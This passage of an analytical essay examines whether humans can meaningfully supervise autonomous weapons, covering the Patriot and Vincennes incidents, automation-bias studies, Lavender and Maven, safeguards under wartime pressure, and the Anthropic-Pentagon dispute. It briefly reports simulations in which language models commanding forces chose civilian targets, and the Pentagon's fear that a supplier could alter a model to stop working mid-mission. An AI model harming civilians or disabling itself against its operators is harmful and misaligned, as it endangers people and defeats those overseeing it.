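- The jet's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure, that the cockpit instruments didn't show.
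- The battery hadn't loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the US, so the crew couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace.

The crew had about one minute to decide, according to the British board. Americans for Responsible Innovation puts it at under ten seconds, but the board had witness statements and is the better source. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

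Commanders then tried to restore human control by keeping the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody had taken a second look. They left the batteries in automatic mode. Less than two weeks later, radar interference created a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the order caused the first available launcher to fire. There was no missile, and the interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. The officer either didn't know that "ready" now meant "fire" or forgot it under pressure.

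The Pentagon's Defense Science Board (2005) judged that Patriot had stopped eight of the nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and probably the ninth. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles. US Patriot units engaged two friendly aircraft, which was a tiny error rate relative to the number of sorties but made up 18 percent of the units' 11 engagements.

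The Army had reason to expect such mistakes. Hawley (2007) reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that earlier tests had shown the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but crew training, which consisted largely of rote drills, never covered this. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had spent 12 years focusing on ballistic missiles and had lost some of the skills needed to track everything else in the air. Hawley concluded that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", whatever its official category.

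### The Vincennes

Fifteen years earlier, a US Navy crew made a fatal mistake even though their ship's computer held the right data. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Iranian airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later, the crew shot down the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

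The ship's Aegis system had tracked the airliner accurately. It showed the plane climbing and received only a civilian identification code from it. The crew nevertheless came to believe that they were facing an F-14 fighter diving toward them. The misunderstanding built up in steps:

1. An operator selected the airliner on his screen soon after takeoff, but the equipment that read identification signals stayed pointed at the airfield. It probably picked up a military code from a plane on the ground.
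2. The operator announced an F-14. The crew had intelligence that Iran had moved F-14s to that airfield and might attack around the Fourth of July.
3. The aircraft didn't answer radio warnings.
4. A crew member began reporting, with growing alarm, that it was losing altitude.
5. The officer advising the captain on air threats passed this on without checking the display in front of him, which showed the plane climbing.

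Navy medical staff who advised the investigators called this "scenario fulfillment", meaning that people under stress unconsciously fit new information to the story they already believe. The captain fired less than five minutes after learning of the aircraft, and perhaps only 20 to 30 seconds after the first report that it was descending. He was also directing the gun battle, during which the ship turned so sharply that it heeled over.

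Accurate reports might not have saved the airliner. Admiral William Crowe, then the top US military officer, wrote in his endorsement of the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) that the altitude error alone probably didn't determine the captain's decision, because he would have had to treat any unidentified aircraft on that course as a threat. But General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report that the aircraft was descending may have been pivotal. Both men were judging their own military, and Crowe put most of the blame on Iran.

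In Crowe's account, the crew of the *Vincennes* misread Aegis more than they distrusted it. The system couldn't identify types of aircraft, and its makers had never advertised that it could, but it displayed the facts from which a calm person might have worked out that the aircraft was a civilian airliner. People often describe the case instead as a crew overruling a correct machine. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), for example, write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that Aegis had identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this.

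Giving supervisors more time would therefore have solved only part of the problem. The Patriot crew had a minute but no independent way to check the computer's label. The *Vincennes* crew had the right information on a screen but was too busy and frightened to use it.

### Experiments on trust in machines

The Patriot accidents show that automation bias can kill people. Researchers also study the opposite error, *algorithm aversion*, which is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when there is good evidence that it is reliable. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied both with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the US, China and Russia. The test went like this:

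1. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail, and practised five times without a time limit.
2. They then classified ten aircraft in partly hidden images, with seven or ten seconds for each.
3. After most answers, they received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst, described as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.
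4. They could keep their answer or change it.

People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to the machine's advice, and those who knew a little relied on it too much. This overreliance levelled off at the highest levels of knowledge and experience. This is worrying for armies, because a short course on AI might move a recruit from slight aversion to overreliance.

The test has clear limits. The participants were ordinary members of the public, and nobody died if they were wrong. The upper end of the curve may also be based on few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 got the AI quiz right. The advice was wrong about as often as it was right, whereas a weapon in service would be right much more often. That could make overreliance worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of studies that found more automation bias when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

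Suppose software errs in one of every 100 attacks it proposes and its operator catches half of the errors, so one attack in 200 goes wrong. If the software improves to one error in 1,000, but the operator comes to trust it and catches only a tenth of the errors, about one attack in 1,100 goes wrong. The system is still much safer overall, but the operator now contributes little. Designers who assumed that the operator would still catch half of the errors would expect one wrong attack in 2,000.

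In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers after advice 6.5 percent of the time, and the civilians 11.6 percent. (The paper's summary statistics give higher rates, 14 and 23 percent, but a similar ratio.) Whether the advice came from an AI or a person made little difference to the cadets. They were nearly twice as likely to change their answer if the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively, while the civilians hardly responded to this.

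Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, and suggest that military education may be the reason. A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that the civilians were worse at the task, so they had more reason to take advice. In the practice rounds they got only 52 percent right, barely better than chance, while the cadets got 77 percent. The civilians also took the test in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI familiar to most people. The cadets' attention to testing is harder to explain this way, and it is encouraging. But the cadets weren't tired, frightened or many hours into a shift.

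### Lavender in Gaza

Most of the public argument about rubber-stamping concerns software that recommends targets to people. A person then selects the target and a separate weapon, usually an ordinary bomb or missile, hits it, so the strike need not involve an autonomous weapon as the Pentagon defines one. But the use of this software is the best available evidence on whether people can review a machine's proposals at wartime speed.

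Israel has used two such systems in Gaza, Gospel and Lavender. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported, citing unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man. Israel's military denied using AI to identify terrorists. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts had to verify each target independently.

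Israel is known to have used software to help produce targets, but how long people spent reviewing them is disputed. Kahn and colleagues think the reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If they are right, giving each analyst more time wouldn't have solved the main problem, because commanders who accept a low level of confidence will get many mistaken targets however carefully their staff follow the rules.

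Getto (2026), in *The Charge of the Silicon Brigade*, describes an operator who must approve a thousand recommendations in one day, and argues that this is rubber-stamping. Over a 12-hour shift, the operator would have about 43 seconds for each. Getto adds that the pattern has "already been documented" in Gaza, but he supports this only by saying that human rights investigators raised serious questions about whether meaningful review was possible.

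### Maven and the school in Minab

The American counterpart is the Pentagon's Maven system. According to Kahn and colleagues, an Army corps that used it before 2026 needed only 20 people to match a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had relied on more than 2,000. This is far more efficient, but it also leaves about one-hundredth as many people who might notice a mistake.

In the war on Iran that began in February 2026, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to give commanders information in minutes that once took hours or days. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reported that the system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That averages about one every 86 seconds, but the time each person had to decide depends on how the work was divided, which the public record doesn't show. Ten teams working in parallel would have had about 14 minutes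 per target, and planners may have approved many of the targets before the war.

An American strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab killed about 120 children, according to Newsweek, and more than 170 people in total, nearly all of them children and teachers, according to Getto. AI's role is much less certain. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Getto says only that the strike "may be" an example of the problem.

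If the intelligence was out of date, a human reviewer could easily have made the same mistake without AI. An analyst who checks a target against the database that produced it will find a match. Only someone with a recent image, or a reason to ask for one, could have caught the error. If reports of ignored warnings are true, the failure was different, because someone noticed the problem and the organization carried on anyway.

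### The comparison with human error

Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that none of this shows machines to be worse than people. They argue that machines should be compared with people in the same conditions, who often make mistakes. The *Vincennes* crew misread accurate data. In the 2003 war, the crew of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it. In December 2024, a US Navy ship shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi missile, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*.

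This reply is partly right, because a supervisor doesn't always make a weapon safer and sometimes only adds delay. Despite his criticism, Hawley thinks a high level of automation is necessary when many ballistic missiles arrive together, because operators who intervene too much will be overwhelmed. In 1991 a single Iraqi missile that Patriot failed to stop killed 28 soldiers, so the nine interceptions of 2003 may well have saved more lives than the three people Patriot killed.

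But in 2003 the Army had options besides an automatic Patriot and a manual one. It could have narrowed the criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles or trained crews to expect false alarms. Either change might have saved the Tornado without letting any ballistic missiles through. It is more useful to compare the machine as it is, people as they are and the best realistic combination of the two. Which performs best depends on the task. No such comparison is possible for the drones now in Ukraine because their error rates aren't public. Even a comparison that favoured the drones wouldn't show that each attack was lawful, which is the standard they have to meet.

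### What training, design and a slower tempo can restore

Training seems to help most when it teaches crews to expect the machine to make mistakes. A Patriot general described the difficulty as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley recommends practice on hard and ambiguous cases instead of drills, and the Defense Science Board wanted exercises with surprises. An army could also test whether operators still check proposals before approving them by slipping false ones into their normal work and counting how many they reject. Airports do something similar when they insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans.

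But progress has been slow. After 2003 the Army taught Patriot crews to question the computer's classifications, but it didn't lengthen their training much. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events departed from the script. Crews also moved on to other jobs before they became truly proficient.

Improving displays is easier than improving crews. After the *Vincennes* disaster, Crowe recommended showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending on the large screen that the captain used. The investigators also suggested making the identification equipment follow the selected aircraft, which would have removed the likely source of the false F-14 identification. Hawley's main complaint about Patriot was that its automatic mode was nearly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator could influence it. But extra decision points help only if the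 crew has some reason to doubt the computer. If Patriot had fired automatically only at ballistic missiles and needed permission to fire at anything else, the crew that shot down the Tornado would probably have given permission, because it believed the label on its radar. The F/A-18 would have been no safer, because the false track looked like a ballistic missile.

Explanations are a less certain remedy. Getto wants a law against acting on an AI's recommendation unless it comes with reasons a person can read. But Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that overly simple or overly demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The designs that worked best made users check the answer for themselves. For instance, an operator might have to classify a vehicle before seeing the machine's label.

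Slowing the tempo is the most dependable remedy where it is possible, and it may take fewer extra operators than commanders fear. To spend 30 seconds on each proposal from the 20 munitions, an army needs two and a half operators instead of one, which means three in practice, and more for busy moments. That is still far fewer than the 60 to 120 people that 20 piloted drones would require at the rate CSIS reports for Ukraine, so an army that says it can't provide the extra operators is choosing to have more attacks per person.

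Slowing down doesn't work in two situations. The crew of a ship or battery under missile attack has to respond as fast as the missiles arrive. They can decide when to switch on automatic mode and what it may shoot at, but they can't usefully judge each shot. The second situation is a munition without a radio link, which no one can supervise after launch, however good the training and displays. Its commander has to do the supervising beforehand, and may have hours to study the map but can't know which vehicle the munition will find.

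## Whether states keep the restrictions in wartime

A commander can limit a weapon before launch only if the government still wants those limits. The proposal's fifth premise is that states will keep both the nuclear exclusion and the programmed safeguards during a war. Peacetime rules are weak evidence for this, because a state gives up little by keeping a safeguard when it isn't fighting.

### The restraint game

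Suppose two countries at war each choose whether to keep the safeguards on their weapons or remove them. If both keep them, each scores 3. If both remove them, neither gains an advantage and more attacks go wrong, so each scores 1. A country that keeps its safeguards while its enemy removes them scores 0, and the enemy scores *T*, for temptation.

| | B keeps safeguards | B removes them |
|---|---|---|
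| A keeps safeguards | A: 3, B: 3 | A: 0, B: *T* |
| A removes them | A: *T*, B: 0 | A: 1, B: 1 |

If *T* is 4, A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by removing its safeguards whatever B does, since it gets 4 instead of 3 if B keeps its safeguards and 1 instead of 0 if B removes them. B is in the same position, so both remove them and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get by keeping them.

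If *T* is 2, each country would rather keep its safeguards as long as the other does, and the danger is mutual suspicion. Let *p* be the probability, in A's judgement, that B keeps its safeguards. A does better by keeping its own if

3*p* > *Tp* + (1 − *p*), which means *p* > 1/(4 − *T*).

When *T* is 2, A has to be more than 50 percent confident in B. When *T* is 2.5, A has to be more than 67 percent confident, and when *T* is 3 or higher, no amount of confidence is enough.

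Wars last longer than one round, which can make restraint easier to sustain. Suppose *T* is 4 and B will respond to a breach by removing its own safeguards for good. If A removes its safeguards, it gets 4 a month until B responds and 1 a month afterwards, compared with a steady 3 for keeping them. Let *d* be the chance that the war continues from one month to the next, and *k* the number of months B takes to respond. A does at least as well by keeping its safeguards when *d*^*k* is at least 1/3. If *d* is 90 percent, that holds as long as B responds within ten months. If *d* is 30 percent, as when a government expects to collapse within weeks, A does better by removing its safeguards even if B responds after one month.

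The scores are invented, but they illustrate why restraint is more stable when the enemy can see a breach quickly and when the safeguard also benefits the country using it, since that benefit lowers *T*. Safeguards differ a lot in both respects.

| Safeguard | Does it serve its owner? | Can the enemy see a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Don't attack friendly troops | Yes, directly | This hardly matters, since the owner wants the limit anyway |
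| Stay away from the enemy's nuclear forces | Yes, if the enemy can retaliate | Yes |
| Disarm at the end of the flight | Partly, since live munitions endanger advancing troops | Sometimes, from unexploded weapons |
| Hold fire when civilians are near | Mostly through the law and allied support | Yes, but it may look like an accident |
| Ask a person before each attack | Very little if the enemy is jamming the link | Rarely |

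The game also assumes that both sides prefer mutual restraint, which may be false. Removing safeguards may mostly harm civilians on the other side. A government that doesn't care about those civilians, or is targeting them, loses little when both sides remove the safeguards. An enemy without autonomous weapons also can't respond in kind.

### Jamming and the cost of asking permission

A drone that needs a person's approval to attack cannot attack once the enemy cuts its link. Suppose an army launches 100 drones at enemy tanks and jamming cuts off 70 of them on the way. If a person has to approve each attack, only 30 can attack, and if 80 percent of those succeed, the army gets 24 hits. If the drones may choose targets themselves after losing the link, and half of all 100 succeed, it gets 50. A commander who counts destroyed tanks will see about twice as many without the approval requirement,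 even if another 15 drones hit the wrong thing.

With these success rates, the approval rule produces more hits only if more than 62.5 percent of the links survive (50 divided by 80). The enemy largely decides how many survive, so each army in Ukraine, by defending itself, makes it harder for the other to keep human control without losing hits.

Armies can give up human control in small steps without appearing to decide to abolish it. Operators of early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, flew it by hand until the final dive, according to Just Security. If the link failed, the weapon could still pursue the target they had selected. Just Security also reports that the drones that attacked Russian bombers in 2025 had software that could adjust their flight after they lost signal and rank targets visually, though CEPA found no direct evidence that they used image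 recognition. Russia's V2U drone reportedly goes further, selecting its own targets where radio doesn't work.

Armed forces may also use a weapon in ways its manufacturer doesn't intend. The Turkish company STM says a human operator is meant to carry out every precision strike with its Kargu-2 drone. A 2021 UN report described the drone's possible use in Libya, without a data link to an operator, against convoys and retreating fighters. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted as a fully autonomous weapon, which STM disputes.

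Autonomy isn't the only way to cope with jamming. Both armies in Ukraine also fly drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which keeps the pilot in control however strong the jamming is, though the cable restricts the drone's range and can snag. Jamming mostly threatens the restriction of having a human approve attacks during the flight. It gives an army no reason to drop a time limit or a cap on the number of attacks, because neither needs a link to the operator.

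### Exemptions, waivers and the missing revision

The US is a useful test case because it has published fairly detailed rules. Some weapons can skip the review by senior officials that the 2023 directive normally requires, as ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) explains. Besides the supervised guns and missiles that protect crewed ships, vehicles and bases, the Department of Defense exempts:

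- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised weapons that protect deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels by attacking objects
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as some jammers

Most of this is sensible, but the exemption for uncrewed vehicles could matter in a crisis. A group of robotic boats could carry weapons that automatically shoot at approaching drones, and this process would not have required a senior official to review them. If the enemy's boats carried similar weapons, the situation would be close to the starting point of a flash war.

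The directive also lets the deputy secretary of defence waive the senior review, though not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need. A country under attack may not be able to wait for a committee, so some waiver is reasonable. But a long war keeps producing urgent needs, so the senior review may stop happening just when designers are making the most changes.

Even without a waiver, the department can rewrite its own directive. In June 2026 Trump ordered it to do so within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review the directive every year after that. The order was part of NSPM-11, the memorandum that also rescinded Biden's rules on AI in national security. No revised version appears to be public as of early December 2026. The department may have missed the deadline or withheld the new text, so outsiders can't tell whether the exemptions have grown.

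The memorandum could support either a looser or a stricter directive. The White House wants agencies to adopt AI faster and remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also wants systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. Under a literal reading of that definition, a munition that flies without a data link is not controllable once launched. The new directive would have to forbid such weapons, exempt them or interpret "as needed" very loosely.

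A law would be harder to change than a directive. A Senate committee has approved rules, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but committee approval doesn't make them law.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the use of drones and robots across the US armed forces. He told troops that "Ukraine's lesson" is the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt". He wants to combine buying weapons with using them, so that soldiers, engineers and entrepreneurs can change designs quickly (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*).

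A team called Project Agincourt is setting up the command. Under its memo of 30 November, the Pentagon must discuss the command's powers with Congress by the end of the year and send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027. Creating such a command requires legislation, but Vincent reports that, according to the memo, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if none comes.

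The command's approved mission is to build cheap uncrewed weapons rapidly and in large numbers, and to win "the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than the US. Like most military mission statements, this one, as Vincent quotes it, includes nothing about safeguards or errors. But people tend to work towards the goals their superiors judge them on, and a safeguard that prevents some attacks makes each hit more expensive.

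A single command could also improve safeguards by collecting reports of mistaken strikes from every service and correcting a fault in all the drones at once, which separate programmes would struggle to do. Whether it does so will depend on its commander and on whether anyone outside the command asks for the error rates.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Some limits on military AI have come from the companies that make it. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept two prohibitions, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and on mass surveillance of Americans.

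Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the following chronology from the court's opinion:

1. In January 2026 Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts.
2. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and demanded that the company accept such a term within three days.
3. Anthropic refused on 26 February.
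4. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk.
5. On 6 March the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical, and within 180 days at most.

Anthropic objected that its models could end up running autonomous armed drones or watching Americans on a large scale. Drinkall's simulations give the first worry some technical basis, because commercial language models that commanded conventional forces sometimes chose civilian targets. Anthropic knows better than most how unpredictable such models can be, and a supplier would normally be expected to warn a buyer about an unreliable part.

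The Pentagon replied that it needed the models for all lawful purposes. The democratic argument for this is serious, because voters can remove a government but have no say over a company's contract terms. The department also feared that a supplier that disapproved of a mission might change the software so that it stopped working, perhaps during a war. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the appeals court's majority opinion, called it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might "manipulate Claude's design" in this way.

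That fear doesn't fully explain the response. The Pentagon could have let the contract lapse and bought from another company. Instead it applied the supply chain label, which also keeps Claude out of other contractors' work for the department. And "all lawful purposes" leaves any limit on autonomous weapons to American law, which doesn't prohibit them.

The courts have ruled differently because the government relied on two legal designations. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one unlawful and held that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for criticizing its views on AI. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude and barring it from defence work, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Anthropic said it disagreed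 and was considering further review.

For the fifth premise, the department's speed matters more than the litigation. Within ten days of Hegseth's demand, it ordered the removal of the supplier that insisted on a limit. NSPM-11 later made the principle general policy. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable a military AI system or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though waivers of up to a year are possible. The policy protects soldiers from a supplier switching off their equipment, but it also prevents companies from enforcing a safeguard the government no longer wants.

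### What happened in Geneva

A treaty on autonomous weapons could make each side more confident that the other will keep the restrictions. In November 2026 the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate one.

Most states wanted to negotiate. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian, 50 states, including Ireland, Brazil, France and Germany, called on 22 October for a strict mandate to negotiate, with 25 days of talks in 2027. Britain didn't join them. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding agreement, Jurist reports. Russia, the US and Israel were among the states that opposed a timetable for binding rules.

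The convention works by consensus, so any one state can block a decision. Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) describes the draft the talks began with. His later article, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), describes how the text shrank.

| When | What the text proposed |
|---|---|
| 23 October | Negotiate and complete a draft protocol by 2028 |
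| Thursday 19 November, evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 am | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 am | "Elaborate" in place of "negotiate", with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

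Løvold favours a treaty and blames both Russia and the US, but in his account Russia made the last objections. Its chief delegate reportedly said he had no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. The states adopted the weakest version shortly before 5 am. Government experts will draft the text in 2027 and 2028, and the states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding.

The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. That is defensible, since the experts must now produce a text that states could later adopt as a protocol. But Russia and the US can each still veto a binding protocol. The convention has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026).

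The majority could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as governments did for landmines and cluster munitions. It might come sooner and be stricter, but it would probably not include the US or Russia, so it would do little to reassure a country that expects to fight one of them.

### American, Russian and Chinese positions

The US requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American diplomats explained in 2016 that the phrase is deliberately vague because the right level depends on where and how a weapon operates. A ship's gun and a drone in a town do need different rules, but it is hard to see how anyone could prove that the US had broken this requirement. In Geneva the American delegation preferred voluntary norms and would largely leave each state to apply existing law through its own controls.

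Russia argues that the law of war already governs autonomous weapons and that any new text must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. It also rejects "meaningful human control" as an international standard for these weapons, as it does for nuclear weapons. On this view, a Russian commander must obey the same law whether a pilot or a program picks the target, and no international rule requires that a pilot pick it.

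China sounds stricter. In 2018 it told the Geneva talks that it favoured banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not their development. Its 2022 working paper separated "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from acceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon has five features: it is lethal, operates without human control for its whole mission, can't be stopped once it starts, kills indiscriminately, and keeps learning in ways that exceed human expectations.

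If the ban covers only weapons with all five features, it will cover hardly any. The V2U kills people, reportedly picks its own targets, and may be impossible to stop once it loses its link. But nothing public suggests that it keeps learning in flight, and Russia would deny that it kills indiscriminately. China could therefore support a treaty on these terms and still build a similar drone. Løvold names only Russia and the US as objectors in the November negotiations, so China may have been able to appear cooperative without giving up much.

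All three positions would let a government at war abandon human approval of each attack without admitting that it had changed its policy.

### Why nobody can easily check the software

Even if the three governments agreed on a rule, they would struggle to verify compliance. A drone that needs an operator's approval to attack can have the same camera, computer and explosive as one that doesn't. The difference can lie in software or operating procedure, which a rival can't see in satellite photos. Anduril's Altius, for example, can complete a mission by itself, but its system design and standard operating procedure reportedly leave the final approval to an operator.

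Cryptography could help inspectors a little. They could record a digital fingerprint of the approved software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program, and compare it with the fingerprint of the software on randomly chosen drones. If 1 percent of the drones carried a different version, a check of 300 would find at least one about 95 percent of the time (1 − 0.99^300).

But, as with nuclear warning software, an army could change the program after the inspectors left, and inspections stop once a war starts. Old treaties worked better because a country that had cut up its missiles needed months or years to rebuild them, and satellites might see the work. A software update takes minutes, and armies have good reasons to issue them constantly. The drone's own computer might also report a false fingerprint, and even a true one doesn't show what the approved program does.

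Wreckage gives some evidence of whether a drone was under human control. Ukrainian investigators noticed that the drones used in Zaporizhzhia had no antennas, and a drone with neither an antenna nor a cable can't have a human supervisor after launch. An antenna doesn't prove human control, because a drone with one may still choose its own targets. A captured computer can reveal more, as it did in Zaporizhzhia, but an army can prevent this by encrypting its code.

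Rules about hardware may therefore be better. A treaty could require a radio link and a battery that runs down after half an hour, or forbid reusable drones that attack without supervision. Inspectors could check these features in a factory, and changing them across 100,000 drones takes longer than a software update. Such rules would limit how long a weapon stays dangerous but not which vehicles it attacks.

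### Reasons for optimism

Commanders have their own reasons to keep weapons under control. A drone that attacks the wrong truck wastes ammunition, and one that turns back towards its own lines can kill the people who launched it. A mistaken strike on a neutral country could bring in a new enemy. Just Security says autonomous weapons can often do more than militaries are comfortable allowing, and it found no reports by July 2026 that the US had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon. This self-interest doesn't depend on trust or inspection, but it is much weaker when a mistake harms only civilians on the other side.

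Some arms limits have also survived severe pressure. In the Second World War, Britain, Germany and the US had large stocks of poison gas, but none attacked the others' armies with it. A gas attack would have been obvious within minutes, and the victim could have retaliated with gas. Japan did use gas in China, where it had little reason to fear retaliation in kind. The repeated restraint game predicts this pattern fairly well.

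The ban on blinding lasers, which states adopted in 1995 under the same convention as the Geneva talks, has instead held because armies had other ways to disable enemy soldiers and so gave up little. Armies also did not yet depend on the lasers when states agreed to the ban, whereas both armies in Ukraine already depend on drones.

The rules on submarines are a less encouraging precedent. Under a 1936 agreement, a submarine could not normally sink a merchant ship until it had put the crew and passengers in a place of safety. To obey, it usually had to surface, which gave up its concealment and exposed it to gunfire. The US had accepted the rule, but it ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

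A rule that a drone must ask permission under heavy jamming is similar, because a drone that obeys it loses what makes it useful. A cap on the number of attacks or a timer that disarms the weapon limits its owner much less, so it is more likely to last through a war. A rule against hunting another nuclear power's missile submarines is closer to the ban on poison gas. It would mean giving up a military advantage, but a sunk submarine is hard to hide, and the country that lost it could retaliate with nuclear weapons.
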